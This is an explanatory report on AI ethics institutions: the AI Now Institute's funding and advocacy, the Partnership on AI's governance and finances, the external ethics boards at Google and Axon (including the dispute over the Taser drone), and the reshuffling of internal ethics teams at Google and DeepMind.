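The institute has since applied its argument about corporate power to many subjects. In 2025 it published *Artificial Power*, a broad report on the industry, and a study of how AI's demand for electricity was weakening nuclear regulation. Its 2026 publications include a guide for state and local governments that want to restrict data centres, a report on apps that hire out nurses by the shift, and research on the security risks of AI agents that companies use to defend their networks.

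Its staff also spend much of their time on policymakers and the press. One senior fellow testified to a US House subcommittee in June 2026, according to AI Now Institute's *Policy Brief Archives*, and others have appeared before city councils in Philadelphia and New York. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims that its products harmed children. In Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026), Kak argued that fines come too late and called for rules that address "the root cause of the business model".

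The institute is sceptical of warnings that AI could wipe out humanity. According to the institute's *Press Archives*, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, considers such claims unsubstantiated and argues that existing methods of risk assessment are a better guide to AI's dangers.

The institute listed 14 people in late 2025 and 21 a year later, although 12 of the 21 were fellows, advisers, or writers and scholars in residence. Only three of the 21, Kak, Myers West and Whittaker, held the senior posts at NYU in 2021.

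The institute's total budget is not public. The new corporation had no tax return on record with Holdings, and the institute's earlier money went through Aspiration's accounts. Recent grants give some idea of the scale. In February 2026 the MacArthur Foundation announced $2 million for the institute's work on AI and national security. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* records that the funders' coalition Humanity AI awarded it another $500,000 in May. With Ford's grant of November 2025, the total is about $2.9 million in seven months, roughly 70 per cent of it from MacArthur. The institute no longer relies on company money, but it could still be in trouble if one foundation changed its priorities.

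### Research institute or advocacy group

InfluenceWatch classes AI Now as an "AI Regulation Advocacy Group" and stresses that its funders are left of centre. It also repeats an allegation by the right-wing news site the Daily Wire that organisations funded by Pierre Omidyar, including AI Now, used their influence to place people in the Biden administration's regulatory agencies. Omidyar's organisations did fund AI Now, and three people from AI Now joined the FTC. But Khan announced the appointments, and neither the funding nor the appointments show that a donor arranged them. The profile also gives the institute's founding date as 2007, ten years too early.

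The word "advocacy" is nevertheless fair. MacArthur, which supports the institute, says the institute "undertakes advocacy" alongside its research, and the AI Now Institute describes its approach as finding and using "actionable policy windows". In October 2026 it co-hosted a People's AI Assembly in New York, where Mayor Zohran Mamdani discussed the expansion of data centres and urged New Yorkers to push back against AI companies, according to the institute. Kak had served on Mamdani's transition team. American charities may campaign on policy and do limited lobbying, so none of this conflicts with the institute's legal status, but the institute has changed a great deal since 2017, when it was a university research centre.

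AI Now calls itself a policy research institute. It says it does not let funders or affiliated institutions dictate what it studies or influence its findings, and that its research shows this. It also says its funding is generally not tied to particular projects, although MacArthur's $2 million is for one subject.

This is a better answer to the charge of capture than to the charge of advocacy, because an organisation can campaign for a cause without taking orders from anyone. A foundation could also have an effect without giving orders, by continuing to renew grants to groups whose conclusions it already shares.

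## The Partnership on AI, founded by the companies it advises

The Partnership on AI has relied on company money from the start, unlike AI Now, which gave it up. Five technology companies, counting Google and DeepMind as one, announced the Partnership in September 2016. The following year it became a charity in its own right, based in San Francisco. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society*, it was set up to "study and formulate best practices" for AI, to improve public understanding, and to give companies, academics and campaigners a place to discuss the technology.

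### A board split in half

The founders addressed the obvious conflict of interest mainly through the make-up of the board. The bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profit organisations, according to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. The board started with six of each. Apple, which had not been part of the 2016 announcement, held one of the company seats, and Google and DeepMind took turns in another.

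The directors approve the overall strategy but do not decide what individual projects conclude, so in principle the staff can publish advice that a founding company dislikes. The companies' main contributions are core funding, which means they come with no conditions on their use.

Although companies and non-profits held equal numbers of board seats, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz chaired the board from 2017 to 2023, according to the tax returns in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, and Apple's Jerremy Holland was chair by 2025. The non-profit half has also included funders. Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation was vice chair for six years, and MacArthur has awarded the Partnership about $3.3 million since 2017. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was also one of the first directors. He was then at OpenAI, which was still a non-profit.

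Other organisations can apply to become partners, subject to the board's approval, and companies that join make a contribution every year. The Partnership had 128 partners in 16 countries by the end of 2024, according to Partnership on AI's *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

The Partnership has no power over the companies it advises, and a company could ignore its advice for years and remain a partner. Its eight tenets are mostly statements of intent, such as a commitment to open research and a promise to "seek to ensure" that AI benefits as many people as possible.

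### How the Partnership makes a recommendation

The Synthetic Media Framework is a set of voluntary practices for people who build, create or share media that AI has made or altered. The Partnership began working on deepfakes (realistic fake videos and recordings) in 2018, and later spent about a year drafting the framework with outside groups. Contributors included social media platforms and start-ups that make synthetic media, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Partnership on AI*. The Partnership published the framework in February 2023. Early supporters included OpenAI, TikTok, Adobe, the BBC and the human rights group WITNESS.

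Supporters had to write a case study of how they had applied the framework to a real problem. Sixteen came out in 2024, in two rounds. The first covered consent, transparency, and harmful and responsible uses, and the second covered how to tell audiences that AI had made or changed something, for example with a label. Staff compared the cases and drew up recommendations for policymakers. Partnership on AI published the last three in 2025, from Google, Meedan and the African civic technology group Code for Africa.

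Companies therefore helped to write the practices, decided whether to support them and then described their own compliance. One of the 16 case studies was by the Partnership itself. OpenAI's Lama Ahmad called the framework "beneficial towards collectively working out ways" to deal with AI's challenges, but the comment does not mention a change to any product.

A published case study is still more demanding than a signature on a list of principles, because outsiders can compare it with what the company does, but it is much weaker than an audit. The framework may have had more effect through governments, which can make rules. A 2024 draft on synthetic content by the US standards agency NIST cited the Partnership's work, as did several other federal documents that year.

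### Access Now resigns

Access Now, an international digital rights group, doubted voluntary ethics when it joined the Partnership in 2019. In *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, it called ethical principles "only a first step" and said they needed binding safeguards to back them up. It resigned on 13 October 2020.

In its resignation letter, Access Now wrote that it had seen no sign of the Partnership changing "the attitude of member companies" or getting those companies to consult civil society systematically. It also said that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. It added that members' views differed so much that the resulting papers were of little use to Access Now, which wanted an outright ban on face recognition and other tools of mass surveillance.

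The more serious complaint is that companies were not changing, because if so, the Partnership was failing at its own task. But any forum that seeks consensus will disappoint a member that wants a ban, and Access Now acknowledged that the Partnership's papers could not match its own positions.

Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied that changing an industry takes time and that the programmes had been running for only two years. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) reports that she cited Facebook and Microsoft's participation in a deepfake detection competition, which the Partnership oversaw, as progress. She also said that some companies had changed how they thought about fairness and transparency, but she would not name them, so outsiders could not check the claim. The Partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed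 to its policy papers either.

Face recognition was the hardest case for the Partnership because Amazon and Microsoft were both well-known vendors. It published an educational guide to the technology but took no position on whether anyone should use it. Yet it had opposed the use of algorithms to assess defendants before trial. The best-known product in that market, COMPAS, belonged to Northpointe, which was not a founding company. Lyons said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most effect. That may be true, and two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are also what one would expect if the Partnership avoided criticising its funders' products.

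Amazon and Microsoft paused sales of face recognition to American police in June 2020, during that summer's mass protests, which are a likelier cause than the Partnership's guide. Lyons also confirmed that the Partnership had done no research on how AI concentrates power in technology companies, the subject AI Now later put at the centre of its work.

Other campaigners have left too. VentureBeat named Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch as members in 2020, but none of them is in the Partnership's lists of partners for 2024 or 2025. It is unclear when or why they left, so their departures can't be counted as protests. The ACLU, which also campaigns against face recognition, stayed and has a lawyer on the board. AI Now also stayed, and its Amba Kak sat on the Partnership's committee on AI and philanthropy in 2024.

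### The money, from 2017 to 2025

American charities file a yearly tax return that anyone can read. The Partnership's returns give these totals, in millions of dollars.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.45 | 0.83 | +6.63 | 6.63 |
| 2018 | 10.25 | 2.99 | +7.26 | 13.89 |
| 2019 | 6.14 | 7.25 | −1.10 | 12.78 |
| 2020 | 7.72 | 8.48 | −0.76 | 12.02 |
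| 2021 | 6.02 | 8.48 | −2.46 | 9.56 |
| 2022 | 6.58 | 8.00 | −1.42 | 8.14 |
| 2023 | 6.46 | 8.00 | −1.55 | 6.59 |
| 2024 | 9.02 | 8.37 | +0.65 | 7.24 |

The early surpluses probably came from the founding companies' multi-year grants, since a charity generally records a firm pledge in full in the year the pledge is made. From 2019 to 2023, when it ran deficits, the Partnership was therefore partly spending money that the founders had already promised. Even so, the reserve fell by more than half, and at the 2023 rate it would have run out in a little over four years. Contributions then rose from $5.9 million to $8.4 million in 2024, and the Partnership also earned about $520,000 in rent that year.

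The public version of the return does not name donors, but one of its calculations indicates how much the large ones gave. A charity of this type normally has to get at least a third of its support from the public or government to keep its status. Over five years, most donors' gifts count towards that third only up to 2 per cent of the charity's total support, which for the Partnership was about $700,000 per donor between 2020 and 2024. According to Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), the Partnership passed easily, with 52 per cent, but about $15 million of its $33.3 million in contributions was above the limit. Large donors therefore gave at least 45 per cent of the contributions, and probably a good deal more, because that figure leaves out the first $700,000 from each. They were not necessarily all companies, since MacArthur awarded $1.55 million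 in those years.

The Partnership reported that its 2024 revenue was 80 per cent corporate, 14 per cent philanthropic and 6 per cent other. It gave the same three percentages for its spending, so one set may be a mistake, though rent does account for most of the 6 per cent. For 2025 it reported 53 per cent corporate and 47 per cent philanthropic revenue. In May 2026 it announced more foundation money, a $500,000 grant from Humanity AI (Partnership on AI, 2026).

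If both years' figures are right, the change was large, but its cause is uncertain. The latest return on ProPublica is for 2024, so it doesn't show whether foundations gave more in 2025 or companies gave less. A few multi-year pledges could also have raised the philanthropic share for a single year. MacArthur, for example, awarded $750,000 in 2025 to cover just over three years.

The word "philanthropic" is also ambiguous. The partners for 2025 include Google.org and the MetLife Foundation, the charitable arms of companies. If they gave money, it is unclear which side of the ratio it falls on. Independent foundations have influence too, and a fairly small group of them funds much of this field. An older version of Partnership on AI's governance page lists six philanthropic funders, and all except Pivotal Ventures had also supported AI Now or the Harvard and MIT fund.

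A more even split of funding makes the Partnership less vulnerable to one company's departure. It is much weaker evidence that the staff feel free to criticise a founder, partly because the companies provide more than money. Advice on synthetic media has little effect unless the companies that make and distribute it take part, and a foundation cannot replace them.

The Partnership has tried to strengthen its independence in other ways. In October 2025 it launched the SAIGE Council, a group of outside researchers who advise it on the rigour and independence of its work. But Partnership on AI's *Workstream* lists a fund that the Partnership and Microsoft launched in December 2024 to support a "new AI expert group". If that group became the council, as seems likely, then a founding company helped pay for the body meant to protect the Partnership from undue influence.

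### What it works on now

MacArthur's grant descriptions list the Partnership's programmes in 2020 and 2022, and the menu on the Partnership's website lists those of October 2026. The table matches them by subject as closely as possible.

| Subject | 2020 | 2022 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safety-critical AI | Safety-critical AI | AI safety |
| Work | AI, labour and the economy | AI, labour and the economy | AI, labour and the economy |
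| Fairness | Fair, transparent and accountable AI | Fair, transparent and accountable AI | – |
| Public participation | – | Inclusive research and design | – |
| People, media and society | Human–AI collaboration; social influences of AI | AI and media integrity | AI and human connection |
| Public benefit | AI and social good | – | Philanthropy |
| Business users | – | – | Enterprise AI |

The website also has headings for public policy and for a European committee.

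The Partnership has worked on safety and labour throughout, although the work has changed with the technology. The safety programme now covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and the Partnership published three reports on them in 2025. The labour programme has produced guidance for companies that hire contractors to prepare the data that AI systems learn from. A 2025 report argued that companies' disclosures about AI mostly leave out its effects on workers.

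Enterprise AI, which began in April 2025, is about organisations that use AI rather than build it. In February 2026 the Partnership planned a forum on the subject with the bank JPMorganChase, which had recently become a partner.

The Partnership's newest work concerns psychological well-being. In March 2026 it held a two-day workshop on AI and suicide prevention for AI companies, clinicians, researchers, civil society groups and people with experience of the problem. On 8 October it launched a programme on the subject and announced eight new partners in mental health. The Partnership says in *AI & Human Connection* that the programme will produce guidance on how general-purpose chatbots should respond to people in a mental health crisis, including those thinking of suicide. The Synthetic Media Framework is the model. A first version was due in late 2026, followed by public comment and a final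 version in 2027.

Most of this is close to the founding purpose. Enterprise AI falls within it because one of the tenets promises to involve business, though the programme also appeals to companies that could become paying partners. The programme could be mission drift, or it could reflect the spread of AI into ordinary businesses.

Dropping fairness as a programme is a bigger change, since unfair algorithms were one of the main worries that led people to found these institutes. The Partnership was still publishing on the subject in 2025, when it issued guidelines on collecting demographic data to detect discrimination. The inclusive research heading was still on the website in February 2026 but had gone by October. The work may have moved into other programmes.

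### Why it has lasted

The Partnership may have survived because it threatens none of its members. It cannot penalise anyone, it took no position on face recognition, and in its early years it did not address the power of large technology companies. All the founding companies were still partners in 2025. The contributions are small for companies of that size, and membership lets them say that they consult their critics.

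The other explanation is that a permanent forum is useful to all sides. Campaigners meet the staff who design AI products, companies hear objections early, and governments get draft practices that industry has already discussed. Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* lists South Korea's AI Safety Institute and Concordia AI among that year's new partners. The increase in foundation money also suggests that somebody besides the companies values the forum. But membership seems to require little of a non-profit, so a long list of non-profit partners is weak evidence of the forum's value. At least one large developer, Anthropic, was on neither the 2024 nor the 2025 list of partners.

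Both explanations are probably right, because companies would be less willing to attend a forum that could hurt them. The Partnership's harmlessness to companies seems to matter more. It has survived the loss of several human rights groups, but whether it could survive the loss of several founders is untested. The guidance on mental health could make such a loss more likely, because OpenAI, Google and Meta are all partners that run chatbots, and the guidance is meant to set out how such products "should and should not be designed".

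## Outside ethics boards at Google and Axon

The Partnership on AI advises many companies without belonging to any of them. Some companies also recruited outsiders to advise them on their own products. Google formed such a board in 2019 and cancelled it nine days later. Axon, an Arizona company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, formed one in 2018 that operated for four years, until most of its members resigned.

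### Nine days at Google

On 26 March 2019, Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to help it apply the AI principles it had published in June 2018 after staff protested its drone contract with the Pentagon. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) listed face recognition and fairness in machine learning as example topics. The council was to meet four times that year, starting in April. Walker, who ran Google's global affairs, wanted to "see what agenda they want to set", according to ITPro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI*.

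Five of the eight members were academics, and a sixth, William Burns, was a former US deputy secretary of state. Critics objected to the other two. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and critics cited her opposition to transgender rights and her views on immigration. Dyan Gibbens ran a company that worked on automation for the energy and defence industries. Google (2019) mentioned in its longer biographies of the members that Fortune had named her as one of the women shaping the drone industry, which counted against her with employees who had just forced Google out of military drone work.

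On Saturday 30 March, Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon, announced on Twitter that he would not serve. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, describe this as a protest against how Google had set up the council. He seems to have been the only member to resign.

On Monday 1 April, employees calling themselves Googlers Against Transphobia demanded in a public letter that Google remove James. More than 2,000 colleagues eventually signed the letter.

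Google cancelled the council on Thursday 4 April, before it had met. A note above Walker's original post said that "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted" and that Google would find other ways to get outside opinions. The note did not mention James or the letter.

The letter probably mattered more than Acquisti's departure. Google could have found another privacy expert, but it depended on its engineers and had given in to them over drones the year before. Removing James alone would also have been awkward because American conservatives were already accusing Google of political bias.

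### How Axon's board worked

Axon's board also met opposition at the start. Axon (2018) announced its first meeting for 26 April 2018, and on the same day about 40 civil rights and civil liberties groups, including AI Now, sent it an open letter. The groups wanted the board to declare some products unethical in all circumstances, above all live face recognition on body cameras. They also said the process would not be legitimate unless it centred on people from heavily policed neighbourhoods.

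Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates whom Axon invited to join its AI ethics board declined, according to the board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). The non-disclosure agreements that members had to sign deterred some of them. By June 2019 the board had 11 members with backgrounds in computer science, law, civil rights and policing. It acknowledged that it was still not as diverse as it should be.

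Axon paid each board member $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of the two annual meetings. It also gave $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, which drafted the agendas and helped with research. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board and later chaired it.

In the board's operating principles, Axon promised to discuss ethically risky products with the board before launching them, explain how its algorithms worked and might be misused, and describe the data used to train them. At first Axon kept these promises so thoroughly that its presentations left little time for discussion. It then began sending short videos in advance. The board reported in 2019 that Axon had never refused it information.

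### The advice on face recognition

The first report's main conclusion was that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify using it on body cameras. The board said nobody should deploy it there until it was far more accurate and worked equally well across races, genders and other groups. It added that even then, no city or state should adopt it without an open, democratic process.

The board asked Axon not to develop face matching, which identifies people by comparing their faces with a database. It did not object to software that only detects faces, because police can use it to blur bystanders before releasing footage.

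Axon agreed to keep face recognition off its body cameras. The Policing Project's *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off* announced the decision on the day the report came out. The decision changed little at the time, since Axon had told the board that nobody at the company was working on face matching for a product. It was still a real concession, because police forces wanted the feature and Axon was the country's largest maker of body cameras.

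The Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board* lists two further reports. One, from October 2019, called for regulation of automated licence plate readers, a market Axon was about to enter. The other reviewed the board's work in 2020. Members credited the board with persuading Axon to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media.

### The Taser drone

In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned to develop a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot, a project it called ION. The members spent more than a year on the idea. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) explains that the board concentrated on the use it found most persuasive. A Taser reaches only 25 feet, so officers facing an armed person often use a gun instead. A Taser on a drone might save that person's life without endangering an officer.

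The board designed a small trial with strict safeguards. A human would make every decision to fire, and the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor approved. Nearly all the members wanted local legislators to authorise its use first. Axon would be able to disable the drones of any police force that misused them.

In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against even this trial. The four in favour thought the safeguards were good enough, given that American police were shooting and killing more than 1,000 people a year. The majority doubted that the country's roughly 18,000 police agencies would follow the rules, because supervision was often weak and officers rarely paid personally for misconduct. A Chicago study of ordinary Tasers gave some support to their doubts. It suggested that officers used force 10 per cent more often once they had Tasers and used their guns no less, although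 use of force declined after Axon changed its training.

On 24 May a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, less than three weeks after the board's vote, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. The drones might sit behind ceiling covers in schools until a remote operator, using surveillance cameras, sent them after an attacker. Fortune (2022) reports that Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, suggested the drone could also ram the attacker if the Taser failed.

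The board had never evaluated drones in schools, and it had warned Axon for years against constant surveillance. Axon told the members about the plan shortly before announcing it, and they objected strongly. "I begged Rick not to go public with the weaponized drone plan," Friedman said in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

Nine members resigned on 6 June, and the board disbanded soon afterwards. Friedman and colleagues, the nine who resigned, say that the board had twelve members by then, which fits the vote of eight to four. Schuett and colleagues give the total as eleven, but that was the board's size in 2019.

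The nine said Axon had broken its commitment to consult them. Their complaint seems justified, because Axon had promised in the operating principles to let the board weigh the pros and cons of a risky technology while the company was still considering it. That promise would seem to apply even if a Taser drone in schools was "an idea, not a product", as Smith told the public, according to Police Magazine. Axon's separate promise of a discussion before launch applied only to products.

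### The two boards compared

| | Google's council | Axon's board |
|---|---|---|
| Written remit | Consider "complex challenges" under Google's AI principles | Advise on AI products for policing, with no power to approve or reject them |
| Choice of members | Google chose all eight | Axon chose the first members; the board proposed and ratified later ones |
| Access to plans | No specific promise | Written promises of early consultation and technical details |
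| Right to publish | Google planned to publish a summary; members could share general lessons | The board published its own reports but kept unreleased products confidential |
| Company's duty to answer | None stated | None stated; the board had to ask for a public reply in 2019 |

Axon's board had better terms than Google's on almost every point and achieved more, but neither company had to follow its board's advice or explain why it had not.

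Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five questions: what it is responsible for, what legal form it has, who sits on it, how it decides and whether its decisions are binding, and what resources it gets. They wrote mainly for developers of the most advanced AI, but both boards are among their examples.

They suggest a special committee should often choose the first members, because a bad choice can destroy the board. What happened at Google supports the warning but is weaker evidence for the remedy, because Google said it wanted diverse perspectives, and a committee with the same instructions might also have picked James. Axon chose its first members itself, and its board survived the civil rights groups' letter, perhaps because those critics did not work for Axon.

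Their advice on legal form is harder to apply because Google's and Axon's boards mixed the two types they describe. External boards are separate legal entities with a contract, while internal boards are made up of employees. The members of Google's and Axon's boards were independent outsiders, but there seems to have been no separate entity that could hold the company to a contract, so each company could end its board as easily as a staff committee. Axon's members had signed legal agreements to keep the company's secrets, but the company's promises to them were only principles on its website.

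Schuett and colleagues expect a board to be more effective if its decisions are binding, though they doubt that many companies would accept this. The only example they found was Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. A binding vote might not have been enough at Axon, where the board rejected a trial of drones for police officers confronting armed people and the company then announced a drone for schools. To stop the announcement, the board would also have needed an enforceable right to review each new use beforehand.

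They warn that a company can influence a board by funding it directly. Axon paid its board directly, but two-thirds of the members still voted against its drone.

### What the resignations achieved

Even when their advice is not binding, board members can make it harder for a company to ignore them. Schuett and colleagues mention public statements, resignations, and pressure from employees and shareholders. The Axon members first tried to persuade the company privately and failed. Axon paused the project within days of the announcement, amid the resignations and a public outcry.

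Friedman and colleagues attribute the pause to the resignations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, whose lawyer Jennifer Lynch was one of the nine, also credited people who had protested on social media (EFF (2022)). The two pressures came at almost the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

The former members were also able to publish a detailed account of their objections in January 2023. Their agreements still covered Axon's secrets, but the drone was no longer secret because the company had announced it. But Axon had agreed to a public report before the dispute, so the members might have been able to publish one without resigning.

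Axon remained interested in the idea after the pause. By January 2023 Smith was talking to teachers and policymakers to try to make armed drones more acceptable, and The Record reported that Axon was still pursuing them for schools. Later that year Axon bought a maker of military drones, according to The Markup.

The main drawback of resigning was that the board members lost access. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the nine wrote that the board had given them "an unparalleled view" of what police technology companies were planning. Once they left, they could respond only to what Axon chose to reveal. They also gave up the threat of resignation, which board members can use repeatedly as long as the company believes them.

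Later in 2022 Axon created the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, with 11 members in the United States and seven in Britain. The members include community leaders and advocates of restorative justice, which partly meets the demand civil rights groups made in 2018. But the new council reviews only "a limited number of early stage products per year", according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*. The old board could not examine everything either, but Axon had promised to consult it about any new technology with substantial ethical risks.

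In December 2025 Axon returned to face recognition with a test on body cameras worn by police in Edmonton, Canada. Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, described the test as early field research and said that the technology had become much more accurate. He gave no error rates and did not say whether it now worked equally well for people of all races, a condition the old board had set. He said the company was acting "with insights from" its new council, which does not necessarily mean that the council approved. He also took credit for the 2019 pause without mentioning the board that had recommended it.

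By 2025 Friedman was off the board, and he told the Associated Press, in a story carried by the Daily Herald, that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert scrutiny. Alberta's privacy commissioner said Edmonton police had not obtained approval for the test, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. The old board might not have opposed the test, since in 2019 it had left open whether face recognition on body cameras could ever be justified. But its members would have expected to see the plan before the cameras were switched on.

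## Ethics teams inside Google, DeepMind and Microsoft

Axon's board members saw only what the company chose to show them. A company's own ethics staff can see far more, but their employer can reassign them, merge their team with another or dismiss them. Between them, Google and Microsoft did all three from 2020 to 2026. The manager a team reports to controls its budget and usually its access to products, so a change in the reporting line is often the best public sign of what a company wants from the team.

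### DeepMind's ethics unit and its bid for autonomy

DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, opened DeepMind Ethics & Society in October 2017. Verity Harding, who had led public policy for Google's European business, ran it with Sean Legassick, a technology consultant. SiliconANGLE reported that they planned to expand the staff from eight to about 25 within a year. Six unpaid outsiders, whom DeepMind called fellows, would advise them.

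Legassick and Harding gave the unit two aims, to help technologists put ethics into practice and to help society anticipate and direct AI's effects. The unit would also fund research by others. Their launch statement did not give it the power to stop a product.

DeepMind seems never to have announced the unit's end, so it is unclear when the name fell out of use. The work continued under other names. In December 2021, DeepMind researchers published a long survey, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021). By the end of 2023, the Responsibility and Safety Council was reviewing the company's most advanced models. The unit was therefore probably absorbed rather than closed, though a council that reviews products is not a direct successor to a research unit.

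Harding later ran a project on AI and geopolitics at Cambridge. One of the six fellows, James Manyika, then at the consultancy McKinsey, joined Google as a senior executive in 2022.

While the unit was getting established, DeepMind's managers were negotiating with Google for more independence for the whole laboratory. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks. According to Singh's (2021) summary of the Journal's story, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, DeepMind's leaders had suggested a partial spin-out or a legal structure used by non-profit groups, because they believed no single company should control such powerful technology. Neither option made financial sense to Google, which had paid more than $500 million for DeepMind and was still covering its losses.

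Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, told staff about the failure on a video call. He added that an ethics board would review DeepMind's work, but most of its members would be Google executives.

Under a non-profit structure, DeepMind's ethics staff might have worked for an organisation with duties to someone other than Google's shareholders. Their position would still have been insecure, because a separate DeepMind would have needed a great deal of money and computing power, and Google was the obvious source of both. Once the talks failed, Google could reorganise DeepMind whenever it liked.

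### Google's Ethical AI team

Google already had its own ethics researchers in California. The Ethical AI team began in 2017, when two colleagues who wanted to make the company's AI products more ethical asked Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who had come from Microsoft the year before, to manage them. Timnit Gebru, known for showing that some face recognition products did badly on people with darker skin, joined as co-lead in September 2018. The team was part of Google Research and reported through managers including Samy Bengio and Megan Kacholia to Jeff Dean, the head of AI.

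Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* describes how the team worked, drawing on more than a dozen current and former employees and academics, most of them anonymous. Dean declined an interview. The team did independent research and advised on products, but its colleagues could ignore the advice. Mitchell wanted colleagues to write "facial analysis" rather than "facial recognition" where that was more accurate, and had to bring in people two levels above her before anyone took the suggestion seriously.

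In the spring of 2020 Gebru wanted to use a public dataset from Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, to test whether its system detected pedestrians equally well whatever their skin tone. Google's lawyers asked the researchers to talk to Waymo first. Waymo's staff then asked them why they were interested in skin colour and what they would do with the results, and months passed before the work could start. Waymo said it wanted any conclusions to be "reliable, meaningful and accurate", and it kept the right to decide whether the researchers could publish.

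Gebru used publication to put pressure on Google. She told Bloomberg that when she could not change something inside the company, she would sometimes publish a paper, which got attention outside and then led to changes inside. Google could weaken this tactic by controlling what its researchers published.

In November 2020 Kacholia told Gebru to withdraw *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of large language models, or to remove the names of its five Google authors. *Stochastic Parrots* warned, among other things, that such models learn prejudice from text on the internet, and it repeatedly mentioned BERT, a Google model that powers many search results in the United States. Gebru refused, set out conditions, and said that if Google could not meet them she would find a suitable last day. On 2 December Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately,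 but she says she never offered it.

Dean said the paper ignored too much relevant research, including work on reducing bias, and that the authors had not given Google the usual time to approve it. The authors replied that they had shown it to others at the company. Several researchers said Google enforced the approval rule unevenly. Dean's criticism may have been sincere, but reviewers who find gaps in a paper normally ask for changes, and Kacholia had asked for a retraction. DeepMind's survey covered many of the same risks a year later, so at least part of the group could write about them.

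The team's members wrote a six-page letter saying they had lost confidence in Kacholia and wanted her out of their reporting chain, according to The Verge. They left her chain in February 2021, when Google put most of its responsible AI staff into a new centre under Marian Croak, a vice president who had previously managed the reliability of its sites. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) described the change as an attempt to stabilise the groups. Croak reported to Dean, who had defended Gebru's removal, so the team's members were still under him and may not have got the change they had hoped for.

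The next day Google fired Mitchell. It said she had copied confidential business documents and colleagues' private data out of its systems. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that she had been sending herself her emails with Gebru about discrimination. The two accounts could describe the same files. Bengio, whom the team regarded as an ally, resigned in April.

Dean also gave Google's lawyers a permanent role in advising on sensitive research and told the ethics researchers to offer solutions when they raised problems. Google said he wanted them to discuss existing remedies, not invent new ones, which is a reasonable request for a scientific paper. The lawyers' role was a bigger restriction, because their duty is to protect the company.

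In May 2021 Croak announced that Google would double its ethics research staff to 200, but gave no deadline. A year later, former team members told Tech Brew that they had seen little progress on staff or funding (*One year after promising to double AI ethics team, Google is light*, 2022). By then Gebru had founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and her former colleague Alex Hanna had joined her. Google had absorbed the Ethical AI team into Croak's centre, where some of its work continued, but the people who had shaped the team had left.

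### The staff who reviewed Google's products

A separate group, Responsible Innovation, had more direct influence over products. Google created it in 2018, after the staff protests over drones, to check projects against the company's new AI principles. Jen Gennai, who had helped write the principles, founded and led it.

*Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* (Dave, 2024) reports that the team had about 30 people and carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023. It sometimes blocked projects, including image generators and voice software that people could have used to make deepfakes. It also prompted Google to limit how its chatbot Bard used personal pronouns, so that users would be less likely to treat Bard as a person. But most product teams could choose not to consult the ethics team, whereas every project had to pass a privacy review.

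In 2022 Google moved the team into the compliance office of its global affairs division. Kent Walker, who had announced the company's short-lived outside council in 2019, led that division. Google said the move would bring "more centralized governance". Some team members feared that they would end up protecting Google more than its users. The 500 reviews came after the move, so the work continued, but their number does not show how strict they were.

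Gennai left her post in January 2024, and Google split the team. It left a tenth of the staff in place and moved the rest to trust and safety, a larger group that fights abuse of Google's services and is part of the same division. Nobody seems to have lost their job. A spokesman said the move put the team at the centre of work that was already part of product reviews, but would not say who would now check projects against the AI principles.

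### Into DeepMind and out again

Responsible Innovation had already lost responsibility for reviewing Google's most advanced models. Fortune (2023) reported that Google merged its Brain research team with DeepMind in April 2023 to keep up with its rivals. Hassabis led the new Google DeepMind, and Manyika, the former ethics fellow, took over what remained of Google Research, including its responsible AI staff. DeepMind's own council, rather than Gennai's team, was responsible for the ethical review of Gemini, Google's main family of models.

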